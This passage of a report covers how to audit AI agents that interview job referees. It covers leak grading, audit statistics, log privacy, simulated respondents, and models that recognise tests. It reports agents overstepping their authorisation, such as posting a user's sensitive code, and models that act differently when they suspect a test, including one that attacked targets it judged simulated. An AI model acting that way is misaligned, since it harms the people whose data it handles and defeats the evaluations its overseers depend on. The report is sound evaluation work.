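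Grading some of these is a matter of opinion. In Tamber and colleagues' study, pairs of people judging the same response agreed on whether it leaked something 78.4% of the time. AI graders also disagreed with each other about leaks. Agreement among four recent models averaged 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Showing them human judgements of other answers to the same task raised this to 0.71. Ebead and colleagues searched for the exact private detail, had a model look for rephrased versions, and had a person decide whenever the two methods disagreed. An auditor could do the same, and also have people label a few hundred calls as examples for the AI grader.

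### The nearest existing test

No public benchmark seems to measure these rates for agents that question people. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers one part of the problem with AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within what their principals have authorised. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped its authorisation. Each task has a contract that lists the instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions go too far. In one task, a user lets an agent consult a forum about a programming error, and the agent posts the user's sensitive code there.

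Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. Oversteps were about as common in completed runs (19.1%), so a nursery that checks only whether it received a reference would miss them.

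In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under innocent pressure (23.5% of runs) than when somebody had planted a malicious instruction (17.6%). One form of innocent pressure is a person without authority making an unauthorised step sound reasonable or caring. Lee does this by saying, "You should really ring my deputy, he knew her better."

Agents that consulted their principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This fits the rule that an agent should ask before it contacts anyone new, but it doesn't prove that asking helps, because more cautious agents may simply ask more. The principal in the benchmark was a model that always answered and always refused improper requests, whereas a human recruiter may be unavailable, or may approve a request without reading it after handling many others.

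An AI judge decided whether each agent had overstepped, and a human checker agreed with it on 97 of 100 runs. In one of the disagreements, a user had asked an agent to send someone the dates of some performances, and the agent also included the venues, cities and ticket tier. Only the checker thought this went too far. The same disagreement could arise if the nursery lets its agent say that Dana has applied for a job and the agent adds that she could start in March.

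The 19.2% isn't an estimate for reference calls, because the researchers built pressure into every task, the agents mostly worked with files and online services, and each run was limited to five minutes. But the contract is easy to adapt. The instruction would be to ask Lee eight questions, and the forbidden actions would include ringing the deputy and mentioning the petty cash.

### How much a clean audit proves

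If an auditor runs 300 independent interviews and finds no leaks, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true leak rate is no higher than about 1%. This is because the chance of seeing no leaks at a true rate of *p* is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of interviews gives nearly the same limit. The agent could therefore still leak in up to about 100 of its next 10,000 calls. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 interviews with no leaks.

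The calculation assumes that the interviews are independent. If the auditor runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and an agent that handles a scenario properly once nearly always does so again, there are in effect only 30 separate tests. The upper limit is then about 10% of scenarios. Rare events also leave the auditor with fewer tests. If only 40 of the 300 respondents refuse to answer and the agent respects every refusal, it could still ignore up to 7% of refusals.

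The grader's mistakes also matter, because most of its flags can be false when violations are rare. If 20 of 1,000 interviews (2%) break a rule, a grader that catches 90% of violations flags 18 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 false alarms, and only 18 of the 67 flags, about 27%, are real.

A vendor that published the raw figure would report a violation rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If it knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the figure by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 2%. But small mistakes in those error rates can change the result substantially. If the vendor believes that the grader wrongly flags 6% of good interviews when it actually flags 5%, the estimate falls to about 0.8%.

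Having a person read all 67 flagged transcripts is safer, and it is far less work than reading all 1,000. The person should also read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because they include the two violations that the grader missed.

### Auditing real calls

Once the agent is in use, the nursery or its vendor can check real transcripts. Estimating how often something goes wrong requires a random sample. Listening to 300 ten-minute calls takes 50 hours, so a small agency will have to sample fewer and accept a wider margin of error. The auditor should also pick out calls where trouble is likely, such as those that ended abruptly or in which the respondent refused a question. These calls are good for finding faults, but mixing them into the random sample would exaggerate the overall rate.

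Complaints reveal faults that transcripts don't, such as a voice that sounded impatient. The agent can give Lee a way to complain at the end of the call, and the nursery can tell Dana how to complain in the message it sends her beforehand. But an agent that gets few complaints may still have many faults, because people can't complain about what they don't notice. Lee will notice if the agent ignores a refusal, but may not realise that the hospital appointments were private if the agent mentions them. Dana would realise at once, but she wasn't on the call. The new partner can't complain if he never learns that anyone questioned his friends.

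Sending a few short questions to a random selection of respondents would help with some of this. The questions could cover whether they knew they were talking to an AI, whether they felt free to refuse, and what they learned about the absent person. The last question could uncover leaks that a grader missed, but it would have to be optional and the nursery would have to guard the answers carefully.

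Auditing takes away some of the subject's privacy, because an auditor has to see a private fact about Dana to decide whether the agent leaked it. A full log contains Lee's opinions, Dana's file and the text the model generated while planning its questions, and leaking it would do more harm than leaking the recruiter's summary. Tamber and colleagues used invented scenarios because collecting and sharing real interactions of this kind would itself violate people's privacy.

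The nursery can limit the damage by deciding who sees what. The recruiter needs the report and the quotations behind it, but not the model's planning. An auditor needs the full log of the sampled calls, with Dana's name replaced by a consistent label such as "Applicant 14". The vendor's engineers need the calls that went wrong, with the details changed. Somebody who doesn't answer to the vendor's sales team should choose the sample. If Dana or Lee complains, they should be able to see the log of their call, except for parts that would expose the other.

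Deleting logs quickly protects people from breaches but can destroy the evidence needed to investigate a complaint. One compromise is to grade every call soon after it ends, keep the scores, and delete the full log on a fixed date unless somebody has complained or the auditor has flagged it. The nursery shouldn't quietly reuse the logs as training data, because Lee agreed only to help with one hiring decision.

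### Why simulated respondents make agents look better

Most of the evidence before an agent's launch will come from simulated respondents, which are easier to talk to than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 AI simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative and gave all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without comment where a person might have objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people.

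A simulated Lee with these habits would answer every question in full and never ask "Why do you want to know?" The score for useful facts would then be too high, and the simulation would hardly test how the agent handles refusals.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An audit that relies on simulated people could therefore miss an agent that treats a hesitant referee in Mumbai as unwilling to talk.

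Simulators can imitate some reactions to questioning. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), simulated trial witnesses gave answers averaging 176 words to open questions, 87 words to closed ones and 68 words under heavy pressure. That is plausible behaviour, but only experiments with people can establish whether a leading question would have distorted a real witness's memory, because answer length doesn't measure this.

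### Models that notice they are being tested

An agent might also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. These scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, and a model may not consider the question during a call.

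*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested.

Researchers disagree about how much suspecting a test changes what models do. In OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning made covert actions rarer, and removing those thoughts made covert actions more common. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The effect may depend on the model and the kind of misconduct. Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse, since Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and attacked them. An audit could therefore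 make an agent look either better or worse than it is.

A simulated call contains many clues that it is a test. The simulated Lee answers instantly in complete paragraphs, no telephone rings in the background, and Dana's file contains four secrets that are too neat. An auditor can make the files messier, but a better test is to hire actors to play referees and mix their calls into the agent's ordinary queue. Each actor would have a file of planted facts about an invented applicant, so no real applicant's secrets would be at risk. The agent would be using its normal phone line and instructions, and would have fewer such clues. Actors cost more than simulators, so a vendor might use a model for the first few thousand interviews and actors for the last hundred. If the agent does noticeably worse with the actors, the vendor should trust those results over the simulated ones.
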